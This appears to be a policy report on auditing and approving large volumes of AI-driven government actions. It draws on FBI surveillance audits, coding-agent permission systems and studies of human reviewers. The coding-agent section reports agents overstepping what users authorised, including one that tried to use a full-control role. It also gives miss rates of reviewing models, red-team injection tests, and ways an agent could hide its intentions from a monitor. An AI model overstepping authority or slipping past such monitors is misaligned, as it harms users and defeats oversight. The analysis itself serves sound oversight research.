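An auditor can estimate an agency's error rate by checking a small random sample of its actions. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of actions. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen actions are unlawful, the estimated rate is 5%, give or take 1.4 points, whether the agency took 100,000 actions or 100 million. An approving body that reads every request needs more staff as the volume grows, but an auditor who only wants to know the error rate does not.

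Samples are also good at exposing a fault that many decisions share. If an AI system misreads one kind of record and so gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a random sample of 149 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. The auditors can then search the log for every other decision that involved that kind of record. Errors in human offices are usually more scattered, although office software can repeat a mistake too, as the FBI found with its bulk searches.

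The third use is deterrence. With 7,215 cases drawn from a million, any single action has a 0.7% chance of review, which would do little to deter someone who meant to break the rules once. Someone who did it 100 times would face a 51% chance that the auditors saw at least one instance, and after 415 times the chance would be 95%. Deterrence also requires that discovery have consequences. Penalties such as losing a job can deter only the people who build, configure or instruct the software, not the software itself.

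### Audits of the FBI's searches

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data have gone through several kinds of audit. Agents must have specific reasons to expect each search to return foreign intelligence. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the National Security Division's regular reviews began to find many improper searches around 2016. Some staff had misunderstood the rule. Others ran "batch jobs", which searched a whole list of names on one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Independent reports a total of 278,000 improper searches, citing a court opinion that became public in 2023.

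In 2021, the FBI began requiring agents to opt in before a search could include Section 702 data, and to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. From 2023, staff who repeatedly ran improper searches through negligence faced escalating penalties.

The 2024 law requires an audit, within 180 days, of every search that the FBI labels as concerning an American, so those searches are no longer sampled. The division still reviews only some of the other searches.

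| Searches covered | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Before the reforms of 2021 and 2022 | About 82% |
| After those reforms, announced in May 2023 | 96% |
| Year to April 2025 | 98.6% |
| Searches about Americans, fact sheet of March 2026 | 98.9% |

The first two rates come from the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing. An FBI statement published by HSToday gave the 96% rate and called it a 14% improvement, which makes the earlier rate 82% if the FBI meant percentage points. The third rate is the inspector general's, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and the last comes from an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The early audits covered searches of surveillance data in general, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that difference.

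The number of searches about Americans also fell, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. If the 98.9% compliance rate held for all of 2025, about 80 searches broke the rules that year. According to DOJ OIG, most violations since the 2024 law were administrative errors such as typos.

Auditing alone does not explain the fall, because supervisors now approve these searches beforehand and agents must write down their reasons. The fall may also have gone too far. Several officials told the inspector general they feared that agents were skipping searches they ought to run. The staff of a federal privacy board raised a similar concern, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a favourable account of the programme on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

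The drop in searches made it much easier to audit all of them. At half an hour per search, reviewing the 2022 searches would have taken 60 people, compared with about four for 2025. If an AI system ran these searches for the agents and the volume returned to the 2022 level, the department would have to find 60 reviewers or go back to sampling.

The FBI's audit office has been shrinking. It was set up in 2020 and has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, according to the inspector general's 2025 review. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division, and its head left the following month. Gizmodo, relaying the *New York Times*, reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed the office. But the inspector general described a merger that still awaited the department's approval in October 2025, and according to the March 2026 fact sheet, the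 office and the National Security Division review every search about an American.

Patel has called this arrangement a "continuous double audit". The inspector general considered it needlessly duplicative and recommended that the division keep reviewing every search, partly because the FBI's office lacked the staff and expertise to take over.

### Searches missing from the list

Auditors who check every case on a list cannot find cases that were never put on it. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court ruled on filters that let analysts narrow a set of search results to particular people, including Americans. Nobody had recorded each use of these filters as a search, so the uses escaped the approvals, written reasons and audits. IBTimes UK relays press reports that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The fact sheet with the 98.9% rate appeared eight days after the ruling.

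The government had still not published the ruling by 27 October, although the legal deadline was 13 September. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, accuses the administration of covering up misuse. Without the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how many of the unrecorded searches were improper. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department now records and restricts each use of the filter as several separate searches, which would allow auditors to check future searches.

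Wrong labels cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. In 2021 the National Security Division found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, and in over 90% of them an agent had marked a search about an American as one about a foreigner. Today a search with that mistake would fall outside the compulsory audit. Auditors can guard against this by also sampling searches that the agency says are outside the audit.

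For AI systems, this suggests that the software should write every action to a log the agency cannot edit, and the auditor should draw cases from that log. An agency that decides what counts as an action can shrink the list of actions without hiding any files, by defining the word narrowly.

### Weighting the sample by risk

Auditors who use a uniform sample spend most of their hours on actions that are almost certainly fine. They can instead sort actions by risk and examine a larger share of the riskiest, as the FBI presumably does with its matrix for surveillance applications. Suppose a scoring system marks 50,000 of the million actions as high-risk. The auditors could examine one in ten of those, or 5,000, and draw the other 2,215 of their 7,215 cases from the remaining 950,000.

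| Unlawful actions in the high-risk group | Average number found | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 of the 100, as chance would give | 0.7 | 53% |
| None | 0.2 | 21% |

With a good score, the same reviewers find about 11 times as many unlawful actions as they would with a uniform sample, and with a useless score they do no worse. The bottom row shows the dangerous case, because an agency that knows how the score works can keep its unlawful actions out of the high-risk group. Sampling from the low-risk group protects against that, so auditors should be wary of cutting it to save time.

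Auditors must also weight their findings before estimating an error rate from a weighted sample. In this example, each high-risk case represents 10 actions and each low-risk case about 429. Eight unlawful actions in the high-risk sample therefore suggest about 80 in total. One unlawful action in the low-risk sample would add about 429 to that estimate, so the total is very uncertain when the low-risk sample is small.

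Whoever builds the score needs to show that it works. The US tax agency uses AI to help choose its cases, and Treasury inspectors examined five of those systems. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that four had no record of data quality tests, though agency staff said they had done them. An auditor relying on a score without such records could not tell which row of the table applied.

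### Rare acts that nobody can undo

Sampling does little to prevent a particular act. An audit within 180 days may be enough for an improper search, but not for an air strike.

Reviewing a sample of actions before they happen hardly helps. If the approving body held back 7,215 randomly chosen actions for review, each of the 100 unlawful actions would still have a 99.3% chance of going ahead, and reviewers would stop fewer than one on average. The weighted sample, with a good score, would stop about eight of the 100.

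Reviewers therefore need to see every grave and irreversible act. If such acts are few, this shrinks the random sample of other actions only slightly. Suppose 1,000 of the million actions are grave and irreversible. Reviewing all of them beforehand would take 500 hours and leave time for 6,215 randomly chosen reviews of the others. If all 100 unlawful actions are among those others, the chance of finding at least one drops from 51% to 46%.

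## AI coding agents: a second model decides which actions a person approves

Private companies already run a kind of triage on streams of machine actions, and they publish more than most governments do about how people behave as approvers. Their evidence comes from coding agents, which are programs that write and change software for a user. These agents read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and some commands can delete data or send it elsewhere.

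Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission by default before each file write and command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. These permission prompts are prior approval in its purest form, with the user, as the approving body, allowing one act at a time.

### How often users agree

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so the difference does not prove that people became less careful. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. There appears to be no published figure for how long users look at a prompt.

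Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, but only 3% of single actions. Part of the difference is taste, since a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But a plan also shows what the agent intends to do and in what order, while a single command in the middle of a job shows very little of either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

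People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction.

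Users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had switched them off at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of sessions started with no prompts at all. About half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Judges cannot turn off requests for their approval in this way, but a legislature can remove the requirement to ask them.

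### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested the prompts on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm for a coding study without being told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A second AI model, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

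The model blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the model allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every prompt therefore added about half a percentage point to the share the model stopped alone.

The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers guarding a live system might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the second model, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not asked for, against 2.4% of those where the second model handled approvals. A model graded the sessions, and people who keep manual approval may do different work.

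### How the second model works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which the second model takes over most approvals. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's own project, run without a check because they change nothing or are easy to undo. The second model assesses the rest. A fast filter, tuned to flag too much rather than too little, checks each action, and a slower check re-examines whatever it flags. If the slower check also flags the action, the system blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

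The second model receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's justification for it. IPCO's officials, by contrast, decide mainly on the applicant's written case. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The mismatch was visible without the agent's justification, and auto mode blocked the action.

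OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. Since April 2026, a separate reviewer agent can give that approval instead of a person, under the same limits and policy (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer agent, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and asked a person in three. Under manual approval, people would have faced all 720 prompts.

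### How often the second model is wrong

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary actions by its employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| OpenAI, invented cases of overstepping | Not given | 9.7% missed |

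The 17% miss rate is the most realistic but also the least precise. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, so it could not include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A model that checked state actions would have to decide whether a judge's warrant covers a particular act, which is a harder version of the same problem. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Their tasks deliberately left it unclear what the user had authorised.

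Outside firms have also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find its weak points, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of such attacks without auto mode, so that test is weak evidence of what the second model adds. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

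### Triage of a million actions

If 100 of 1,000,000 actions are bad, a model that misses 10% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones will flag 90 bad actions and about 5,000 good ones. People then review about 5,090 cases, and 10 bad actions go through without review.

At half an hour each, the 5,090 cases take about 2,500 hours, or two to three reviewers a year instead of the 500 needed to read everything. A random sample of 7,215 actions would take longer to read and turn up far fewer bad ones. The reduction in work depends on the error rates holding outside the tests.

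The next table applies Anthropic's published rates to the same million actions. It uses the miss rates from the 52 real cases, so the numbers of bad actions are rough.

| Rates | Cases people see | Bad actions among them | Bad actions that pass | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (10% missed, 0.5% wrongly flagged) | 5,090 | 90 | 10 | 2,500 hours |
| Anthropic's filter and slower check (17%, 0.4%) | 4,080 | 83 | 17 | 2,000 hours |
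| Anthropic's fast filter alone (6.6%, 8.5%) | 85,100 | 93 | 7 | 42,500 hours |

Without the slower check, a person would see about ten more bad actions, but finding each one would take roughly 4,000 hours of reading. Few budgets would cover that. Someone still has to decide how much people will review, and that decision determines how many unlawful acts go ahead.

The reviewers must then recognise the bad cases, which make up one in 57 of the cases they see. If they refused only 13.6% of the bad cases, as the testers did, they would stop 12 of the 90. Reviewers may look harder when they know that a model has flagged a case, and experiments on people who miss rare cases give a better idea of how much harder.

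### Who would own the model

A programmer who approves a bad command usually suffers for it, and can watch the agent and interrupt it. A person whose phone the state is searching can't watch the search or stop it. The interests of approver and applicant therefore differ more in government than in a software firm, and it matters more who owns the triage model.

In both products, the company that makes the agent also writes the default rules, which users can adjust, and makes the model that checks the agent. The equivalent in government would be an agency that ran its own triage and passed the flagged cases to a judge. That might be a useful internal check, like the questions a minister's officials ask before a warrant is signed, but the judge would review only the cases the agency chose to send.

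To have real control, the approving body would need to hold the rules and logs itself and test each new version of the reviewing model before use. Developers update these models often. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer about a week before Anthropic published its comparison. IPCO, whose budget had no extra money for rising requests, would struggle to keep up with such frequent updates.

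Testing also needs a method that can find rare misses. In the worked example, ten bad actions are among the 994,910 that nobody reads, and a random sample of 7,215 unread actions has only a 7% chance of including any of the ten. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the approving body could instead slip a few hundred requests it knows to be unlawful into the stream and count how many the model flags. With 300 such requests, it could measure a 10% miss rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, but only for the kinds of abuse someone had thought to imitate.

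### Whether the two models share faults

Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because an agent built to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle. The models in the two roles can still come from the same developer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade reviews by other Claude models, warns that language models can favour outputs like their own.

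Using the 10% miss rate assumes that the triage model's errors are independent of those of the system it checks. Suppose half of the 100 bad actions stem from one misreading, such as taking a common slang phrase for a threat, and the triage model misreads it too. It would pass all 50 of those and five of the others, so 55 bad actions would go ahead instead of ten. Tests on other kinds of cases would still show a 10% miss rate.

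A model from another developer would reduce this risk, though developers train on much of the same public text. The approving body could give both systems the same difficult cases and measure how often they fail together. If both fail on the same cases, the second check adds little, as with two officers who check the same face match. OpenAI's team says people should not rely on its reviewer against an agent that hides its intentions, because a request can look harmless when it arrives.

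### Who sets the threshold

Meta, the owner of Facebook, relaxed a threshold for approving code without a human reviewer as its reviewers came under pressure. Code changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI, and colleagues were reviewing a falling share of them within a day. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system that scores each change for risk and approves many of the safer ones without a human reviewer. The system had reviewed 535,290 changes, of which 331,720 took effect. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, and during the rollout Meta relaxed one from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%.

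Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that gap is expected because the system picks out safe changes, and the gap does not show what a human reviewer would have caught. The risk score also misses some harmful changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of all changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At those rates, if 100 of a million actions were bad, people would review 100,000 actions and 40 bad ones would pass without review.

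Meta can see the effects of relaxing a threshold because people usually notice broken software, but people whom the state wrongly puts under surveillance seldom find out. An agency with a backlog could therefore loosen its threshold year after year without a rise in complaints, much as some British police forces overused the urgent grade for their data requests. To prevent this, the approving body would have to set the threshold, or the law would have to fix a maximum miss rate and require regular tests against it.

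### Whether anyone approved the rest

A programmer who leaves auto mode on has accepted its decisions in advance, if only by not changing the default, but nobody has accepted them on behalf of a surveillance target. If a statute requires a judge to approve each act, the 994,910 unflagged actions have no approval, even if the error rate is low.

A legislature could change that by treating the judge's approval of the triage rules as approval of every act that passes them, which would make the judge's task resemble the yearly review of Section 702. The legislature could instead count the model's decision as the approval, but then no person would give reasons or answer for a mistake. Or it could drop prior approval for low-risk acts and have a supervisor review them later, as the Dutch did for some steps in cyber operations.

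Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its figures on prompts support it only for routine commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, or 8,000 in a million. Four reviewers could read those in a year, spending half an hour on each action. The irreversible share would be higher for hacking or arrests.

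Meta's rules suggest when it might be safe to approve a whole class of actions at once. When a fixed program makes the same mechanical change in thousands of files, a person approves the program once. When an AI model writes each change, the output varies, so every change gets its own check. Unlike choosing the next suspect, adding a suspect's new phone number to a tap that a judge has already approved is close to a mechanical change.

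## Experiments on people who review with AI help

An approving body that is short of time could also give its reviewers an AI assistant but still have the reviewers make every decision. This keeps review meaningful only if reviewers with the assistant stop more bad requests than reviewers without it, including requests that the assistant wrongly recommends approving. Researchers have tested AI help on law students, military cadets, members of the public and, in Pakistan, serving judges.

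### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The experiment closest to warrant review concerns default judgments, which a court grants when the person being sued does not respond. As with a warrant, the judge hears only one side. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year in debt cases, and staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each. A case file has about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page.

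The researchers checked 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as an expired time limit, should have ruled out judgment. In 10%, the award should have been smaller, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. Of 92 randomly sampled requests, six had a defect of the most serious kind, and the court had rejected none of them.

The team then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and split them at random into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. One group also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file.

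| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Fatally defective cases rejected | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Excessive claims caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Cases without a fatal defect wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |

The students with AI made about half as many mistakes as those without it and took three quarters as long. They caught most of the system's wrong recommendations but accepted some on points that unaided students got right.

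The students without AI also did much better than the court, which had rejected none of its six fatally defective cases. They had a checklist and two and a half times as long per case, and students in an experiment may be more willing to reject cases than court staff. The comparison rests on few defects, but it suggests that more time and a checklist could improve the court's review more than the AI would.

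The time saved is small compared with how much AI could increase requests. A reviewer who needs 26% less time per case can decide 35% more cases. If requests rose tenfold, a court would still need more than seven times as many reviewers.

### Seeing the machine's opinion first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion a person sees. Thomson Reuters describes an older study in which anchoring and other biases influenced 167 US federal magistrate judges, the officials who issue most federal search warrants.

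*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's opinion. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers invented the AI's opinions and made the third one contradict the evidence. One group saw the AI's opinion first and could confirm or change it, while the other gave its own rating first.

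In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong opinion gave the rating that matched the evidence, against 37% of those who saw the opinion first. After the people who had judged first saw the opinion and could revise their answers, only 43% of them gave the correct rating, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong opinion, and 58 gave the correct rating, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". A judge ruling on a warrant has no middle option, except perhaps to narrow the request, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 67 would have approved a warrant.

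In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI opinion was wrong in three of the cases. People who saw a wrong opinion before judging gave ratings about ten points closer to it than people who judged first. When the evidence pointed to innocence, for example, those who saw the wrong opinion first gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for those who judged first. Seeing a correct opinion first made no significant difference. Once both groups had seen the wrong opinions, only about 30% of each got all three of those cases right.

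These results support asking a judge to decide first, but only if that first decision counts. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should then give a second opinion and another person should settle disagreements, but they did not test this arrangement. If the judge and the AI disagreed on one request in ten, the arrangement would require 10% more human reviews.

### How often people follow wrong advice

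*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an identification task in which people made their own choice before seeing a computer's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials, and US Military Academy cadets did so less often. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. An approving body should worry about both mistakes, because a reviewer can let a bad request through by ignoring a correct warning or by accepting a wrong recommendation.

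The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval systems require more work to refuse than to approve. In Utah, a judge approves a warrant with one click but gives a reason for a denial.

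Officials in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. An official who wants to change a rating needs a second person to confirm it. This rule was presumably meant to prevent careless changes, but it also makes it easier to leave a wrong rating alone.

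The laboratory evidence is mixed, and the kind of participant seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did something close to their real work. This is encouraging for experienced judges, though experts in experiments rarely have hundreds of other cases waiting.

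### Whether a person improves on the model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review of mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern (g = −0.23).

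*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, but adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. A reviewer who cannot tell when the AI is wrong will change some of its correct answers and leave some of its mistakes in place. If models keep improving, reviewers will change correct answers more often.

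These averages come from very different tasks and vary widely. AI agents also did the search and data extraction for the 2026 review, and only 30 papers at each stage were checked by hand. The Los Angeles experiment is a partial exception to the pattern. On most requirements, students with AI were slightly more accurate than students alone or the AI alone, although the advantage over the AI was not statistically significant.

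Approving bodies also exist partly so that someone outside the agency can refuse its requests, and average accuracy doesn't measure this. If the agency controls the AI, high accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the AI will handle a request that the agency badly wants approved.

In the 2026 review, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This suggests a useful design. For data requests, software would check phone numbers and officials would judge necessity. The review describes this analysis as exploratory because the experiments with divided tasks may also have differed in other ways.

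### Summaries, explanations and objections

A summary saves time when a reviewer reads it instead of the file, but that reviewer cannot notice what the summary leaves out. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original text cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, possibly because the students went back to the complaints. A judge with six minutes per warrant might read only the summary.

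AI explanations have mixed effects. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI help when it came with explanations. Other studies, cited by Worledge and colleagues, found that free-form explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. Both can be true because a persuasive explanation helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. Explanations that point to evidence the reader can check seem to reduce the harm, which is why the Los Angeles system quotes the file.

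*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in parole decisions and found that they made the decisions fairer. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This includes agreement with correct advice, so the measure alone cannot show whether people overlooked mistakes.

The quality of an AI's reasoning may also be a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights and gave reasons. Human graders scored 60 of these answers, and the thoroughness of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08). The sample is too small to rule out a weak link, but a judge should not treat an AI's thorough-looking case for a request as a reason to approve it.

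| Kind of help | Who tried it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives its view after the person has judged | Members of the public, on guilt | Better first judgments, but wrong advice then removed the gain |
| AI checks each requirement and quotes the file | Law students, on debt cases | Half the mistakes, a quarter less time |
| AI highlights passages | Law students, on complaints | 30% less time, no measured loss of quality |
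| AI summarises the file | Law students, on complaints | No gain in speed or quality |
| AI explains itself without citing evidence | Participants in several studies | More wrong recommendations accepted |
| AI argues against approval | No legal experiment found | Unknown |

The Los Angeles system resembled an AI that only checks whether a request is complete and consistent, though it also recommended an answer. One of its seven checks compared the sum a company requested with the sum in the company's original complaint. Students with AI caught 17 of the 18 excessive claims, six more than students without it, but they also wrongly objected to slightly more of the other cases.

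The missing experiment in the last row matters because almost every approving body hears only from the applicant. At the US surveillance court, a staff lawyer already lists the weak points of each application for the judge. An AI system could do this for any number of requests. But if it objects to every request, most of its objections will be to sound ones, and judges may stop reading them. An experiment would need to run long enough to show whether this happens.

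### Language models in the judge's place

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The study varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent. The judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, which adds that this could be a sign of fallibility or wisdom.

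According to a commentary by Rapoport and a federal judge, the model and the judges worked from the same packet of facts, briefs and summaries. That makes the comparison fair, but it removes the hardest part of approving a warrant, which is noticing when the packet is missing something.

Other tests found weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. Their factual accuracy averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate. One examiner commented that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". These models and GPT-4o are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but better writing would not make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

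Models' answers also vary less than people's. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' answers to questions about what is reasonable clustered much more tightly than people's did. In Utah, some judges approved nearly every warrant application and others approved fewer than 80%. Using a single model there would stop officers from waiting for a lenient judge, but any request that fooled the model once would fool it every time.

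### Missing what is rare

Security staff who search luggage for weapons and doctors who check breast scans for tumours almost never encounter one. Psychologists reproduce this in the laboratory by changing how often a target appears among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an older experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among experienced staff of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

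People who rarely find anything look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target, which is partly reasonable. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. If half of all requests are bad, 94% of requests with the sign are bad. If only 1% of all requests are bad, that share falls to 14%, and a reviewer who refuses every request with the sign will be wrong about six times out of seven. Reviewers soon learn to ignore the sign, although they should respond to it by reading the file more closely.

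Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling people whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

Adding known bad cases to the ones people review can raise the share of bad cases and also measure reviewers' attention. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The evidence that this improves detection is weaker than the evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people read each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

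Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers miss a bad application. A British judicial commissioner decides about 555 matters a year. If IPCO added 50 invented applications that the commissioner ought to refuse, the workload would grow by 9%. With a true miss rate of 30%, the estimate for one commissioner would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, and the pooled estimate for all 13 commissioners to within 3.5. The agencies would have to help make the invented cases look real, and IPCO would have to withdraw any that a commissioner approved.

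After triage, raising the share of bad cases also takes little extra reading. In the earlier example, people review 5,090 flagged actions, of which 90 are bad. Planting 466 more bad actions would raise the bad share from under 2% to 10% and add 9% to the reading.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with images, and reading an affidavit is a different task. The closest evidence from text is the test of coding agents, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. But they were answering quick prompts, and a judge who reads a whole file might stay alert for longer.

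### What happens when courts use AI

In the largest experiment with serving judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law. The third received only the general training.

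Training on the AI tool quadrupled judges' use of it. It also steered them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. In a district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and written judgments improved slightly.

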